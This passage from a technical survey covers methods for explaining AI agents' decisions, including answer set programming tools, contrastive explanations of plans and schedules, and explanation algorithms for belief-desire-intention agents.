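└─ not musician(d)
   ├─ donkey(d)
   └─ sold(d)  (assumed)
```

Because s(CASP) works backwards from the question, it doesn't need to ground the program first. Muñiz Castro repeats an example in which somebody goes to the opera on any day when they are not at home. They are at home on Monday and look after a baby on Tuesday. When asked which days the person can go, s(CASP) returns one answer that covers every day except those two, although the program contains no list of days.

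Muñiz Castro points out that one can't tell directly whether two of s(CASP)'s trees belong to the same answer set. This is a problem for a robot that has two possible plans and is carrying out one of them, because a question about where the blue block ends up could return a proof from the other plan. xclingo and xASP2 avoid the problem by starting from the answer set the robot is using.

### Why this answer set?

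s(CASP)'s tree goes in a circle. The manager sells the donkey because it is not a musician, and it is not a musician because the manager sells it. This is not the kind of circle that the definition of a support graph excludes, in which a conclusion supplies its own positive ground. It passes through two conditions with "not", and such a circle is how these programs express a choice, like the pair p ← not q and q ← not p. The other answer set has a mirror image of it, in which the donkey is a musician because the manager doesn't sell it. The facts about the donkey are the same in both, so no derivation from those facts could favour one over the other.

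All three explanations are correct, but a justification only derives a conclusion within one answer set. It need not explain why the solver returned that answer set. Geibinger (2023), in *Explainable Answer-set Programming*, observes that explanation methods generally explain why something is true in some answer set, not why it is true in all of them.

To find out whether a conclusion depended on a choice, one can add a constraint that forbids the conclusion and run the solver again. If the program then has no answer sets, the conclusion was unavoidable. Forbidding old(d) leaves no answer sets, so the donkey is old whatever the manager decides. If sold(d) is forbidden instead, the answer set in which the donkey is a musician remains, so the sale depended on the manager's choice.

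The blocks plan has the same gap. Suppose someone asks why the blue block is on the table at step 2. The trace leads back to the robot putting it there at step 1, and then to the choice rule, which would also have let the robot put the block back on the orange one. The robot didn't do that because it would have missed its goal. The program states the goal as a constraint, which has no head, so an algorithm that looks for rules with matching heads will never find it. Čyras and colleagues report a similar complaint about the first expert systems, whose traces lacked information about the system's goals and its strategy for reaching them.

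Eiter and colleagues hold that "there is no better explanation" when a conclusion rests on a choice rule and the rest of the answer set doesn't force it. This seems right for the donkey, but it isn't right for a robot with a goal, because the goal can rule out the alternatives even though it never appears in the derivation.

One tool in their survey, UCOREXPLAIN, could in principle include the goal in an explanation. It uses proof by contradiction, searching for a preferred set of rules that is inconsistent with the conclusion being false. These rules need not have the conclusion in their heads, so they can include constraints. But the search uses only simple inferences, which may not be enough to show that every other plan fails.

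### Explaining what is absent

People also ask why something is not the case, and Trieu and colleagues explain why this is harder to answer. If a conclusion is in the answer set, at least one rule for it has a true body, and pointing to that rule is enough. If the conclusion is absent, every rule that could have produced it must have failed, and the explanation has to give a failed condition for each rule.

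For example, the orange block is not in the robot's hand at step 1. Two rules could have implied that it was. The law for picking up blocks does not apply because the robot did not pick up the orange block at step 0. The inertia rule does not apply because the block was not in the hand at step 0. An explanation that left out either rule would be incomplete, since the omitted rule might have applied.

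xclingo can't give this explanation. The nodes of a support graph are the conclusions in the answer set, so an absent conclusion has no node and nothing for an arrow to reach. Sometimes the designer can get round this by using the stronger negation, ¬. The blocks rules include a constraint that a block on something is not in the hand. This yields "¬in_hand(orange)" as a conclusion in its own right, with the orange block's position on the table as its support. Any method that can explain true conclusions can then explain this one. But the designer has to write such rules in advance for everything whose absence might need explaining.

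xASP2 records four kinds of reason for a false conclusion, apart from those it settled at the start:

- Every rule that could produce it has failed.
- Its truth would violate a constraint, or force another rule to produce something false.
- A choice rule has already selected as many alternatives as it permits.
- The tool assumed that it was false.

Alviano and colleagues illustrate this with a blocks problem. The best plan begins with the robot lifting block a off block b, but a user in a hurry wants it to put a on the table at step 0 instead. xASP2's graph shows that the robot cannot do this because it is not yet holding a and a constraint forbids impossible actions.

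Trieu and colleagues allow a cycle as long as everything in it is false. If the only rules for a and b are a ← b and b ← a, then a is false because b is, and b is false because a is. This is acceptable because default negation doesn't require positive grounds for treating either as false. xASP2 avoids drawing such cycles by marking these conclusions false in its first step.

Tools also differ in how much their explanations include. Muñiz Castro compares explanations of why a bomb did not go off. The bomb was set to explode when two catches were up, and both were up, but it was wet. xASP2's explanation contained only the fact that the bomb was wet, while s(CASP)'s tree also listed the two catches. The shorter explanation is easier to read, but the longer one would let an engineer see that drying the bomb would be enough to set it off.

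### What the tools can handle

An explanation tool is useful to an agent only if it can process the agent's program. The planner for the blocks robot needs a choice rule, and its dislike of stacks needs a weak constraint. Other programs use disjunction, which lists alternatives in the head of a rule, or aggregates, which count or add things up, as in "at most three blocks on the tray". Eiter and colleagues' survey gives this picture of eight tools in 2026:

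| Tool | What it explains | Disjunction | Choice rules | Weak constraints | Aggregates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xclingo | True conclusions | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| xASP2 | True and absent conclusions | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| s(CASP) | True and absent conclusions | No | No | No | No |
| UCOREXPLAIN | True and absent conclusions | No | Yes | No | No |
| LABAS | True and absent conclusions | No | No | No | No |
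| spock | Faults in a program | No | No | No | No |
| Ouroboros | Faults in a program | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| DWASP | Faults in a program | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

LABAS presents explanations as arguments that support or attack one another. The last three tools are debuggers, which help a programmer find out why a program lacks the answer sets it should have.

The weak constraints column shows the most serious limitation for agents with preferences. Only DWASP accepts weak constraints, and it does not explain individual conclusions. None of the other tools could explain that the robot put the blue block on the table because stacking it would have incurred a penalty. Eiter and colleagues found no method designed to explain why an answer set is the best one, but they suggest doing so indirectly, by adding a constraint that demands a lower penalty and explaining why the program then has no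 answer set.

Some of the gaps are smaller than they look. Muñiz Castro got around s(CASP)'s lack of choice rules by writing the choice as a circle of "not" conditions, though this added some meaningless statements to the proof. He also demonstrates xclingo on a program that uses an aggregate to add up the pollution in a river, which conflicts with the "no" in the table. He had to rewrite that program for xASP2, which accepts aggregates only in a restricted form. Support also changes between releases. xASP2 was the fourth system in its line in about two years, and its predecessors handled less of the language.

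### How long an explanation takes

Alviano and colleagues timed xASP2 on a commercial program with 420 rules and 651 facts, which grew to 4,261 rules after grounding. The developers had expected one answer set but got two. Over ten runs on an ordinary laptop processor, xASP2 took an average of 14.85 seconds to explain an unexpected conclusion in one of the answer sets. Its graph used only 30 of the 420 rules and 11 of the 651 facts, so a programmer looking for the mistake would have had far less to read. Only one of the graph's 20 end points was an assumption.

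The researchers then picked ten conclusions at random and had xASP2 explain them against two answer sets. Explanations took 14.79 seconds on average, with almost no variation. This suggests that most of the time goes into processing the program and rebuilding the answer set, which xASP2 has to do whichever conclusion it is explaining. xclingo took between 0.7 and 2.3 seconds to explain Muñiz Castro's blocks plans, but on a different and simpler program, so the figures don't show which tool is faster.

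A fifteen-second wait is acceptable in a debriefing after a mission, but it is too long for someone who sees the arm reach for the wrong block and wants to know why before it gets there. Eiter and colleagues propose building explanation into the solver, since current tools mostly have to reconstruct reasoning that the solver has already done.

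## Why this action and not another

Tracing the robot's beliefs back from the blue block on the table ends at the choice rule. This doesn't explain the robot's purpose, because the robot lifted the block at step 0 to prepare for what it would do at step 2. Mota and Sridharan therefore give their robot a second procedure, which examines later steps in the plan. It answers "why action X at step I?" using executability conditions, the rules about when an action is impossible.

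1. Take each action that the robot carried out after step I, and find the executability conditions for it.
2. Check whether any of these conditions made the later action impossible at step I.
3. If that condition no longer held at the next step, treat it as a reason for action X. The answer names the later action and the condition.

When asked why it picked up the blue block at step 0, the robot answers that it had to pick up the orange block, and that the orange block was below the blue one. It gives this answer because it went on to pick up the orange block at step 2, it can't pick up a block that is below another, and the orange block was below the blue one at step 0 but not at step 1.

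The same procedure explains why the robot put the blue block down at step 1. The robot can't pick anything up while its hand is full, and its hand was full at step 1 and empty at step 2. The procedure also works for actions that meet a requirement of a later action, because the rules express each requirement as a ban on acting when it isn't met. For example, a robot picks up a pitcher because it can't put down a pitcher it isn't holding.

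The procedure does not cover two kinds of action. The last action in a plan has no later action to make possible, so its reason has to come from the goal. An action may also prevent an obstacle that has not yet arisen. If a robot recharges at step 3 so that it can still move at step 10, its battery was not empty at step 3, and the second step of the procedure finds nothing.

Mota and Sridharan tested the procedure on 100 questions about real scenes and 100 about simulated ones. When the robot could use the rules it had learned, 94% of the statements in its answers about real scenes belonged there, and the answers included 94% of the statements they should have. Both figures were 95% for simulated scenes. With some rules missing, the answers included 65% of the expected statements for real scenes and 59% for simulated ones. Answers about beliefs had suffered much less from the missing rules.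 A likely reason is that three of the five missing rules were executability conditions, which this procedure needs.

### Actions the robot could not take

To answer "why not action X at step I?", the robot finds the executability conditions for X that the answer set satisfies and gives them as the reason. In one example, the robot put a blue cube on the table at step 1, and someone asks why it did not put the cube on a tennis ball. The robot answers that it believes tennis balls have an irregular surface, since one rule forbids putting an object on anything with such a surface.

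If the condition is itself a conclusion, the robot can trace it further back. Mota and Sridharan show the resulting tree for the question of why the robot did not pick up a purple cube at step 3. One branch starts from the rule about covered objects and leads back to when the robot put a blue cube on the purple one. Another starts from the rule about a full hand. Either condition alone would have stopped the robot.

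With the learned rules, the answers to these questions included every statement they should have, and about 95% of their statements belonged there. But the researchers wrote each question by randomly changing one detail of an action in the plan and asking why the robot could not do that instead. This wording presupposes that the action was impossible, so the scores are little evidence about alternatives the robot could have taken.

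One of their examples includes an answer that their procedure could not have produced. The robot has to put a yellow ball on the orange block, and someone asks afterwards why it did not pick up a toy pig. It replies that the pig is not related to the goal. This is a sensible reply, but the procedure searches for violated executability conditions, and those conditions do not mention goals.

### Alternatives that were possible but worse

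The gap matters most for an agent with preferences. In the earlier example, there is a green block on the table, and the robot puts the blue block on the table because stacking incurs a penalty of 1. If someone asks why it did not use the green block, the robot finds no rule that made this impossible, so it gives no answer.

The remedy is to force the alternative, solve the problem again and compare the results. For the green block, we add the constraint

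```
← not occurs(putdown(blue, green), 1)
```

which excludes every answer set in which the robot does anything else at step 1. Here are the results for three alternatives:

| Forced alternative | Result of solving again | Why the robot did not do it |
|---|---|---|
| Put the blue block on the green one at step 1 | A plan with three actions and a penalty of 1 | It would have left a stack |
| Put the blue block back on the orange one at step 1 | No plan with three actions, but one with five | It would have taken two more actions |
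| Pick up the orange block at step 0 | No plan of any length | The orange block was covered |

The solver supplies only the middle column. In the first two cases, the robot finds the reason by comparing the two plans. In the third, there is no second plan, so it has to find the reason another way.

In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) developed the general version of this method for automated planners. They treat the alternative as a property φ that a plan may have. For a planning problem Π, they construct a restricted problem Π × φ, whose plans are plans for Π that have φ. The planner solves the restricted problem, and the person compares the new plan with the old one. The person can then add another restriction and repeat the process, or go back and try a different one.

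To find out which questions such a system must handle, the researchers showed planning scenarios to 15 people and collected 168 questions. Of these, 151 were about why the plan was one way rather than another. In 75 of them, people asked why the plan included an action, in 35 why it used one action rather than another in a particular situation, and in 17 why it left an action out. The rest of the 151 were about order and timing.

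Many planners return a valid plan without proving that it is the best one, so the comparison may show that the forced alternative is better. The person's question has then exposed a flaw in the original plan, and an honest explanation has to include it.

*Explanation Generation for Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Path Finding with Optimal Resource Utilization* (Bogatarkan and Erdem, 2020) describes a program that uses ASP to plan routes for warehouse robots, which must avoid one another and recharge their batteries on the way. An engineer can ask 14 types of question, such as why a robot waits at a certain place at time s. To answer that one, the program adds a constraint against the robot being there at both s and s + 1, then solves again. If it finds a plan, it reports that the robot did not have to wait and shows the alternative, which may be better or worse than the original.

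If no plan exists, the program replaces the constraints relevant to the question with weak constraints and solves again. For a question about waiting, these are the constraints about collisions, obstacles and the places the robot must visit. The solver returns a plan that breaks as few of these constraints as possible. If this plan contains a collision with another robot, the robot waited to avoid that collision. Penalties for breaking these constraints have a higher priority than penalties for long routes, so the solver never adds a collision to save time.

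Relaxing constraints also handles the case left empty in the table. If we force the robot to pick up the orange block at step 0 and turn the ban on lifting covered blocks into a penalty, every resulting plan incurs that penalty. This identifies the ban as the reason, as Mota and Sridharan's procedure does by looking up one rule. Relaxing constraints is slower, but it also works where their procedure fails. For example, if we forbid the robot to recharge at step 3, the relaxed program can show that the robot's battery would be empty before it arrived.

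### Policies and penalties

Saying that the alternative would have raised the penalty by 3 explains little unless the listener knows what the 3 stands for. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, July 2026) describes agents whose penalties come from written policies, so the policy can serve as the reason. A policy is a rule about which of the agent's possible courses of action its designers prefer. These policies are part of the program the agent plans with, unlike norms imposed on an agent after it has learned how to behave.

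The policies are written in AOPL, the Authorization and Obligation Policy Language, designed by Gelfond and Lobo. An authorization policy determines whether the agent may perform an action, and an obligation policy determines whether it must perform the action or refrain from it. The examples in the table are for a self-driving car, and e stands for an action.

| Kind of policy | Form | Example |
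|---|---|---|
| Strict authorization | permitted(e) if condition, or ¬permitted(e) if condition | The car may not drive through an intersection with a stop sign unless it has stopped |
| Strict obligation | obl(e) if condition, or obl(¬e) if condition | The car must stop if pedestrians are crossing |
| Default | Either of the above with "normally" in front | The car may normally drive through on a green light |

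Defaults allow exceptions, and a statement of the form prefer(d₁, d₂) determines which of two conflicting defaults applies. Strict policies have no exceptions, but the agent can still break them and incur a penalty.

Merhout and Inclezan's main example is a program that schedules hospital nurses. A few constraints are absolute: every shift needs at least one nurse, for instance, and no nurse can work two shifts on the same day. Twenty policies carry penalties. One forbids understaffing, one is a default that a nurse's two weekly days off should be consecutive, and the other 18 record what individual nurses prefer. Slightly shortened, the staffing policy is

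```
¬permitted(staffing(C, D, S)) if shift_lb(S, LB), C < LB
```

where C is the number of nurses on shift S on day D and LB is the smallest number that shift needs. Breaking this policy costs 5 + (LB − C). If the night shift needs three nurses and has only one, the penalty is 5 + (3 − 1) = 7. With two nurses it would be 6. Breaking any of the other policies costs 3, because a shortage of nurses threatens the hospital's work and a disappointed nurse does not.

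Weak constraints make the solver minimise the total penalty, so the penalties also determine which violations it accepts to avoid others. Leaving a shift one nurse short adds 6, and overriding three nurses' preferences adds 9. If it must choose between them, the solver will therefore leave the shift short, which the hospital may not have intended. Giving staffing a higher priority level would prevent this. An explanation in terms of policies can at least alert someone to such a trade-off.

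A person asks a question by filling in a template, which a Python program turns into a constraint. One question is why a nurse called Zelda had 3 February 2024 off. This was the 34th day of the year, so the constraint is

```
← assigned(zelda, 34, weekly_day_off)
```

The program solves the problem again and finds a 3-point penalty in the new schedule for breaking the policy that Zelda's first day off should be a Saturday. Each policy comes with an English sentence, so the program can explain that if Zelda had not had that day off, the schedule would have gone against her preference for Saturdays.

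The second question is why Howard did not work the day shift on 8 February. This time the constraint requires the assignment instead of forbidding it. No policy mentions Howard, so the solver has to try to fit him in around everyone else's preferences, and its search stalls. The researchers stop the solver if it produces no new schedule within five seconds, and they use the last one it produced. In that schedule Yanni, who prefers days, works the night shift. The program reports that, with Howard on the day shift, "all possible schedules would violate policies", and gives Yanni's preference as an example.

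The evidence for this answer is weaker than for Zelda's. Because the solver had not finished, there might still be a schedule that gives Howard the day shift and breaks no policies. His original shift would then have been an arbitrary choice between equally good schedules, and Yanni's preference would not have been the reason for it. The program adds a note that other schedules may violate different policies, but doesn't mention that one may violate none. Five of the 12 people who read this explanation in a small survey wanted more information.

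### Rules for the fact, rules for the foil

The original nurse schedule broke no policies, so every penalty in the second schedule counted as a reason. Usually both solutions have flaws, and most of what explains one also explains the other. In *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), Miller argues that two complete explanations, one for the fact and one for the foil, are longer and less relevant than an account of where they differ.

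Eiter and others defined this idea exactly for ASP in 2023. Mallinger (2025), in *Towards Implementing Contrastive Explanations for Answer-Set Programs*, restates the definition and builds the first general tool for it. The definition starts with a program P and an answer set I of P. A person sees a set E of conclusions in I, called the fact, but expected a different set F, called the foil, none of which is in I. They also specify a set S of rules they take for granted and a set A of extra facts that could have been true. The definition has three stages.

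1. **Change the program as little as possible.** Find a part P′ of the program that includes all of S, and a selection A′ of the extra facts, such that P′ and A′ together have an answer set that contains F but not all of E. P′ must be as large as possible, so that adding any more of the original rules would make this fail.
2. **Derive both outcomes.** Let Q₁ be a minimal set of rules from P that yields E, and let Q₂ be a minimal set of rules from P′ and A′ that yields F. Let Q_Δ be the rules that P has and P′ lacks.
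3. **Remove what the outcomes share.** The contrastive explanation consists of three sets:

C₁ = Q₁ \ (Q₂ ∪ S), C₂ = Q₂ \ (Q₁ ∪ S), C_Δ = Q_Δ \ S

Here the backslash means "without". C₁ contains the rules that yield the fact, C₂ the rules that would yield the foil, and C_Δ the rules that would have to be removed.

Eiter and colleagues illustrate the definition in their survey with the 25-year-old donkey. In the original program, the manager could either sell the donkey or keep it as a musician. They now add a constraint against musicians older than 21:

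```
← musician(D), age(D, A), A > 21
```

Only the answer set with sold(d) remains. Someone who takes the facts about the donkey for granted asks why the manager sold it rather than making it a musician. As long as the new constraint is in the program, the donkey can't be a musician, so P′ has to leave it out. Removing this one rule is enough, because the answer set with musician(d) then returns. The explanation is:

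| Part | Rules |
|---|---|
| C₁: why the manager sold the donkey | Old donkeys that are not musicians are sold; donkeys over 10 are old |
| C₂: how it would have become a musician | Donkeys that are not sold are musicians |
| C_Δ: what would have to go | Nobody over 21 can be a musician |

A trace of sold(d) omits every constraint, so it would have left out the third part, the part most people would want. The constraint belongs in the explanation because it blocked the foil.

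The same applies to the robot's goal, which its program also states as a constraint. Suppose someone asks why the robot put the blue block on the table rather than back on the orange one, and accepts everything except the goal. Without the goal constraint, the robot can put the block back. The choice rule yields either action, and the person accepts that rule, so C₁ and C₂ are empty. Only the goal remains, and the robot can answer that putting the block back would have stopped it from reaching its goal in three actions.

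A person might instead know the goal but not know that the robot can't lift covered blocks. If we leave only that rule open to removal, we have to remove it, because without it the robot could put the blue block back and still pick up the orange one at step 2. Both answers are correct, and which one the robot gives depends on S. The definition can therefore account for what the listener already knows, but someone has to supply that information.

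The extra facts in A are needed when removing rules is not enough. Mallinger's example is a program that classifies a bird as a crow because it has dark wings, when the user expected a magpie. Removing the fact about dark wings prevents the conclusion "crow", but the program can't conclude "magpie" without the extra fact that the bird has white wings. The explanation consists of dark wings, white wings, and the removal of dark wings. It leaves out the beak and feathers because the two birds share them.

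One question can have several such explanations. In Mallinger's example, a graph has three nodes, nodes one and two are each linked to node three, and linked nodes must differ in colour. Node one is green and node two is red, so node three has to be blue. His tool returns six explanations for why node three is not green. Two of them make a single change, dropping either node one's colour or node one's link to node three. The other four each include one of these changes and add more. The definition should exclude all four, because it requires P′ to keep as many of the original rules as possible.

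Later work tries to make the comparison itself more precise. *Rethinking Explanations* (2026), on description logics (languages for defining concepts and how they relate), points out that separately computed explanations for the fact and the foil may have nothing in common. The person then has to compare them unaided, and there is no way to define which pair is best. In *Why this and not that?*, Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025) likewise compute causes for both outcomes and compare them explicitly, though for propositional logic and using ASP. *From Facts to Foils* (2025) focuses more on what the person can do next. For smart homes and similar environments, it explains how to get the expected outcome with the fewest changes, either by meeting the conditions of a rule that would produce it or by deactivating the rules that prevent it.

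The 2023 definition does not solve the problem of the green block because it covers all answer sets, not only the best ones. The plan that uses the green block is already an answer set, so nothing has to be removed and all three parts of the explanation are empty. This correctly implies that the robot could have used the green block, but the listener still doesn't learn why it chose not to.

### Why is this plan the best one?

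Comparing a plan with one alternative shows only that the plan is better than that alternative. A person might also ask why no other plan is better. No ASP method is designed to answer this question, so the remaining option is the indirect method that Eiter and colleagues suggest, requiring a lower penalty than the plan's and explaining why no answer set meets that requirement.

For example, suppose there is no room on the table, so the robot's best option is to put the blue block on the green one for a penalty of 1. If we add the constraint that the penalty must be 0, no plan with three actions remains. A debugger such as DWASP can then look for a minimal unsatisfiable set, a set of rules that can't all hold together but could if we removed any one of them. Here five requirements conflict: the robot must end up holding the orange block, it can't lift a covered block, its hand holds one block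 at a time, the table has no room, and it may not stack blocks. So the robot had to put the blue block somewhere, and the only place left was on another block.

This is a good explanation because the conflict is small. In a hospital schedule, the reason no better solution exists may involve dozens of nurses, and according to the survey, nobody yet knows how to present such a conflict to non-experts. Priority levels also complicate the added constraint, because a single total no longer determines which plan is better.

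The method uses only the plan's cost, so it gives the same explanation for every plan with that cost and can't explain why the agent chose one of them over the others.

An agent can often avoid most of this work when it compares its choice with a single alternative. *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025) considers agents that each choose a value for a variable and try to keep the total cost of all their constraints low. In its example, a variable's original value costs 2, while one constraint alone makes the alternative cost at least 3. The explanation can leave out the other constraints, because they could only make the alternative worse. The same argument works for the green block. Any plan that puts the blue block on it has a penalty of at least 1, and the robot's actual plan has a penalty of 0, so the robot can give this answer without working out the rest of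 the alternative plan.

### When nobody names the alternative

These methods need a foil, and people often leave it out. Lipton objected to the usual default, "why P rather than not P?", because it calls for all the causes of P. His objection has less force if the agent can solve the problem again. When we forbid the action, the solver returns the best plan without it, and that plan becomes the foil. The question about Zelda worked this way, since nobody had suggested what she should do on the Saturday instead. So did the 75 questions in Krarup and colleagues' study that asked why the plan included an action at all.

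But the solver's foil may not be the one the person had in mind. Krarup and colleagues retell a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton, who was asked why he robbed banks and said it was because that was where the money was. His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner presumably wanted to know why he robbed anything.

The blocks robot could make Sutton's mistake. Suppose someone holds out a hand for the blue block and asks why the robot put it on the table. If we only forbid that action, the solver will choose the green block instead, and the robot will answer that it avoids making stacks. That answer would baffle the person, who wanted to know why the robot didn't hand them the block.

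One solution is to make the person choose the foil, as Mallinger's tool does. Another is to cover several foils at once. For agents programmed with explicit goals, *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) combines the reasons against every alternative that could have replaced the action. This is safer than guessing the foil, but the answer gets longer as the number of alternatives grows. Miller reports Lipton's condition that a fact and a sensible foil should have largely similar histories, which helps limit the number. For a robot, this suggests considering only what it could have done at the same step, in the same situation.

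A conversation may be better than any of these. The robot can name the alternative the person most likely has in mind, for example by replying that it used the table rather than the green block to avoid making a stack. If the person meant a different alternative, they can say so, and the robot can answer again.

### The cost of solving again

Each further question may require another run of the solver, and that run can be much harder than the one that produced the plan. The solver can stop once it finds a plan that works, but to show that an alternative action cannot lead to the goal, it has to rule out every plan that includes that action. Deciding whether an ordinary ASP program has an answer set is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every program.

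In a test with four robots on a 22 × 22 grid, Bogatarkan and Erdem asked why one robot's plan was not shorter. The program took 31 seconds with ordinary constraints and 2,249 seconds when it used weak constraints from the start. It therefore relaxes the constraints only after a first attempt has found no plan.

In Mallinger's tool, the foil may also depend on rule instances that ordinary grounders discard, so he wrote a grounder that keeps nearly every instance. Not counting grounding, the tool took about 27 seconds to explain why a queen could not go on a certain square in a puzzle with 31 queens on a 31 × 31 board. A similar question about a 25 × 25 Sudoku, with about half a million ground rules, took 306 seconds. For a graph with 125 nodes and five colours, the time ranged from 167 to 1,799 seconds depending on the node in question, so a user can't easily predict how long an answer will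 take.

An agent that has to answer quickly should therefore start with the method that needs the least computation. Looking up executability conditions requires only the answer set the agent already has. If that finds nothing, comparing the penalty for the alternative action with the total penalty for the actual plan may answer the question. If it doesn't, the agent needs to force the alternative and solve again, relaxing constraints only if no plan exists. If it runs out of time, it should answer that it found no better plan, which is a weaker claim than that none exists.

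Whichever method the robot uses, it must reason about the problem as it stood at the time of the decision. It therefore has to store the rules and penalties from that moment as well as its beliefs.

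## Goals, beliefs and preferences as reasons

The programmer of a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent has already written its alternatives into the program, so it doesn't have to solve the problem again to find out what else it could have done, as an agent that computes its own plans often does. Its beliefs are what it currently treats as true, its desires are its goals, and its intentions are the plans it has committed to. In principle an agent can have a desire that it never pursues, but many applications ignore this. The robots in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) adopt every desire as a goal immediately, so "desire" and "goal" mean the same thing there.

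### How the agent picks a plan

Mohajeri Parizi, Sileno and van Engers, in *Integrating CP-Nets in Reactive BDI Agents*, define a plan as a rule with three parts, ⟨e, c, p⟩. The event e triggers the plan, the context condition c has to follow from the agent's beliefs, and the body p is a list of steps, each of which is an action or a subgoal. Here are two plans for a household robot, from an example that Davies and Esfandiari (2026) use in *Ex-Plan*. They are in AgentSpeak, a well-known language for programming BDI agents:

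```
+!has(owner, beer) : not has(beer) & available(beer, fridge) & at(fridge)
    <- open(fridge); get(beer); !has(owner, beer).

+!has(owner, beer) : at(fridge) & not available(beer, fridge)
    <- order(beer, 5).
```

Both plans trigger when the robot gains the goal that its owner should have a beer. If the robot is at the fridge and there is beer inside, it takes one out and carries on with the same goal. If there is none, it orders more.

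The agent repeats a cycle:

1. It updates its beliefs from its sensors and adds new events to a queue.
2. It takes an event and finds the relevant plans, which are those that the event triggers.
3. It keeps the applicable ones, whose context conditions hold.
4. It picks one of these, usually the first in the program, and adds it to its intentions.
5. It carries out the next step of an intention. If the step is a subgoal, it becomes a new event.

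The agent never searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, so it can do only what its plans cover. It is also only partly declarative, because its goals and conditions are explicit statements but its plan bodies are lists of instructions, like a conventional program.

### The options as a tree

A goal-plan tree shows all the ways in which an agent could reach a goal. Winikoff and colleagues use the example of getting coffee at a university. The kitchen has free but bad coffee, and its machine needs a staff card. A colleague called Ann has a machine in her office that makes good coffee, also free, but she has to be there. The coffee shop sells very good coffee. In the tree, square brackets contain the condition for each option:

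```
getCoffee (choose one)
├─ [a staff card is available] getKitchenCoffee (in order)
│  ├─ getStaffCard (choose one)
│  │  ├─ [own card] getOwnCard
│  │  └─ [colleague available] getOthersCard
│  ├─ goto(kitchen)
│  └─ getCoffee(kitchen)
├─ [Ann is in her office] getOfficeCoffee (in order)
│  ├─ goto(office)
│  ├─ getPod
│  └─ getCoffee(office)
└─ [has money] getShopCoffee (in order)
   ├─ goto(shop)
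   ├─ pay(shop)
   └─ getCoffee(shop)
```

The lowest nodes are actions, and the others are goals. Each action can have preconditions, which must hold before it, and postconditions, which hold after it. For some goals, the agent must do everything beneath them, in a fixed order or in any order. For others, it chooses one option, and *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* distinguishes three kinds of choice. In a free choice, the agent may take any option whose condition holds. In an ordered choice, it takes the first option whose condition holds. In an exclusive choice, no two conditions can hold at once. Both choices in the coffee tree are free.

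### Reasons for an action

The algorithm answers "why did you do X?" by collecting desires, beliefs and valuings, the three types of reason that Malle found in people's explanations of deliberate action. It needs the tree and a record of what the agent did and which conditions held.

1. Include every goal above X in the tree, except those that are choices. "I wanted coffee" adds nothing to "I wanted kitchen coffee".
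2. Include the preconditions of X and of every action before it. Leave out any that an earlier step in the plan was bound to bring about. Being at the shop is a precondition of getting coffee there, for example, but walking to the shop takes care of it.
3. Include the conditions attached to X and to the goals above it.
4. At each free choice above X, include the failed condition of every option that was unavailable.
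5. At each free choice above X, include a preference for the chosen option over every option that was available.

An ordered choice adds only the failed conditions of earlier options to the explanation, and no preferences. An exclusive choice adds neither, because the chosen option's condition already implies that the other options' conditions failed.

Suppose the agent fetches its own staff card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. A colleague's card was also available and the agent had money, but Ann was out. Someone asks, "Why did you get your own card?" The answer has six factors:

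| Factor | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| I wanted kitchen coffee | The only goal above the action that is not a choice |
| I had my own card | The precondition of getting it, and also the condition for that option |
| A staff card was available | The condition for kitchen coffee |
| Ann was not in her office | The failed condition for office coffee |
| I prefer my own card to a colleague's | The choice of card |
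| I prefer kitchen coffee to shop coffee | The choice of coffee |

In the 2021 version of the algorithm by Winikoff and colleagues, the answer can also include a factor such as "I needed to pay in order to get coffee from the shop" if the action brings about a precondition of a later one. Such factors give some of the reasons for the order of steps in a plan body, much as Mota and Sridharan's procedure does for a computed plan.

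### Removing what also supports the alternative

Six factors are a lot for a question about a card. If the person wanted to know why the agent didn't borrow a colleague's, most of them are beside the point, since the agent would have wanted kitchen coffee and found Ann's office empty either way. In February 2026 Winikoff extended the algorithm to questions of the form "why did you do X instead of F?". The extension treats the foil F as a filter on the full answer:

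- It drops every goal that lies above both X and F, along with the condition attached to that goal.
- It keeps the preconditions of X but drops those of earlier actions. Someone who asks about X presumably found nothing odd in what came before it.
- It keeps failed conditions and preferences from choices that lie above X but not above F, and also from the lowest choice that lies above both. At that choice the two options part, so removing it would remove the decision that the question is about.

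Getting one's own card and getting a colleague's both lie under getStaffCard, getKitchenCoffee and getCoffee. The filter therefore drops the desire for kitchen coffee and the condition that a staff card was available. The two options branch at getStaffCard, so the filter keeps the preference between the cards. The choice of coffee is higher up, so the filter also drops Ann's absence and the preference for kitchen over shop coffee. The remaining factors are that the agent had its own card and that it prefers its own card to a colleague's.

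How many factors the filter removes depends on where the two options diverge in the tree. If the person asks why the agent got its card instead of going to the shop, the lowest shared goal is getCoffee, at the top of the tree, so all six factors remain. Two of them, Ann's absence and the preference between the two cards, have nothing to do with the shop. They remain because the filter keeps every factor from the choice where the options diverge and from the choices below it on the agent's branch, even when a factor concerns a third option.

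### Which alternatives count

The agent also needs to know which foils make sense. Ideally, a foil is an action that the agent didn't do but could have done instead of X. Checking this exactly would mean exploring other possible runs of the program, so the paper uses a test on the tree. F is a valid foil for X if the lowest goal above both is a choice, X can be the first action under one of its options, and F can be the first action under another. By this test, the valid foils for getting one's own card are getting a colleague's card, going to Ann's office, and going to the shop.

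When the person names no foil, the agent considers all the valid ones and drops a factor only if it would drop it for every one of them. For the card question, it drops none, because the shop is a valid foil and the agent keeps all six factors when contrasting with the shop.

The test can also leave an action without any valid foils. By the time the agent walks to the kitchen, it already has the card, so walking there can't be the first action of the kitchen option, and no other choice lies above it. The combined answer for all valid foils is then empty. An agent that uses this definition would need to give the full answer instead, or explain the earlier action that committed it to the kitchen.

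### How much shorter the answers are

To measure how much shorter contrastive answers are, *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* reports a test on 1,000 random trees, each with at least 20 nodes and at most five levels. Nodes at the maximum depth were all actions, and every other node below the top level had a 50% chance of being one. Each goal had between two and five children. Winikoff based these values on a published tree for an agent that makes pancakes, which has 22 nodes, 14 of them actions. For each action in each tree, a program generated a run that included the action, then compared the full answer with the contrastive answer for every valid foil.

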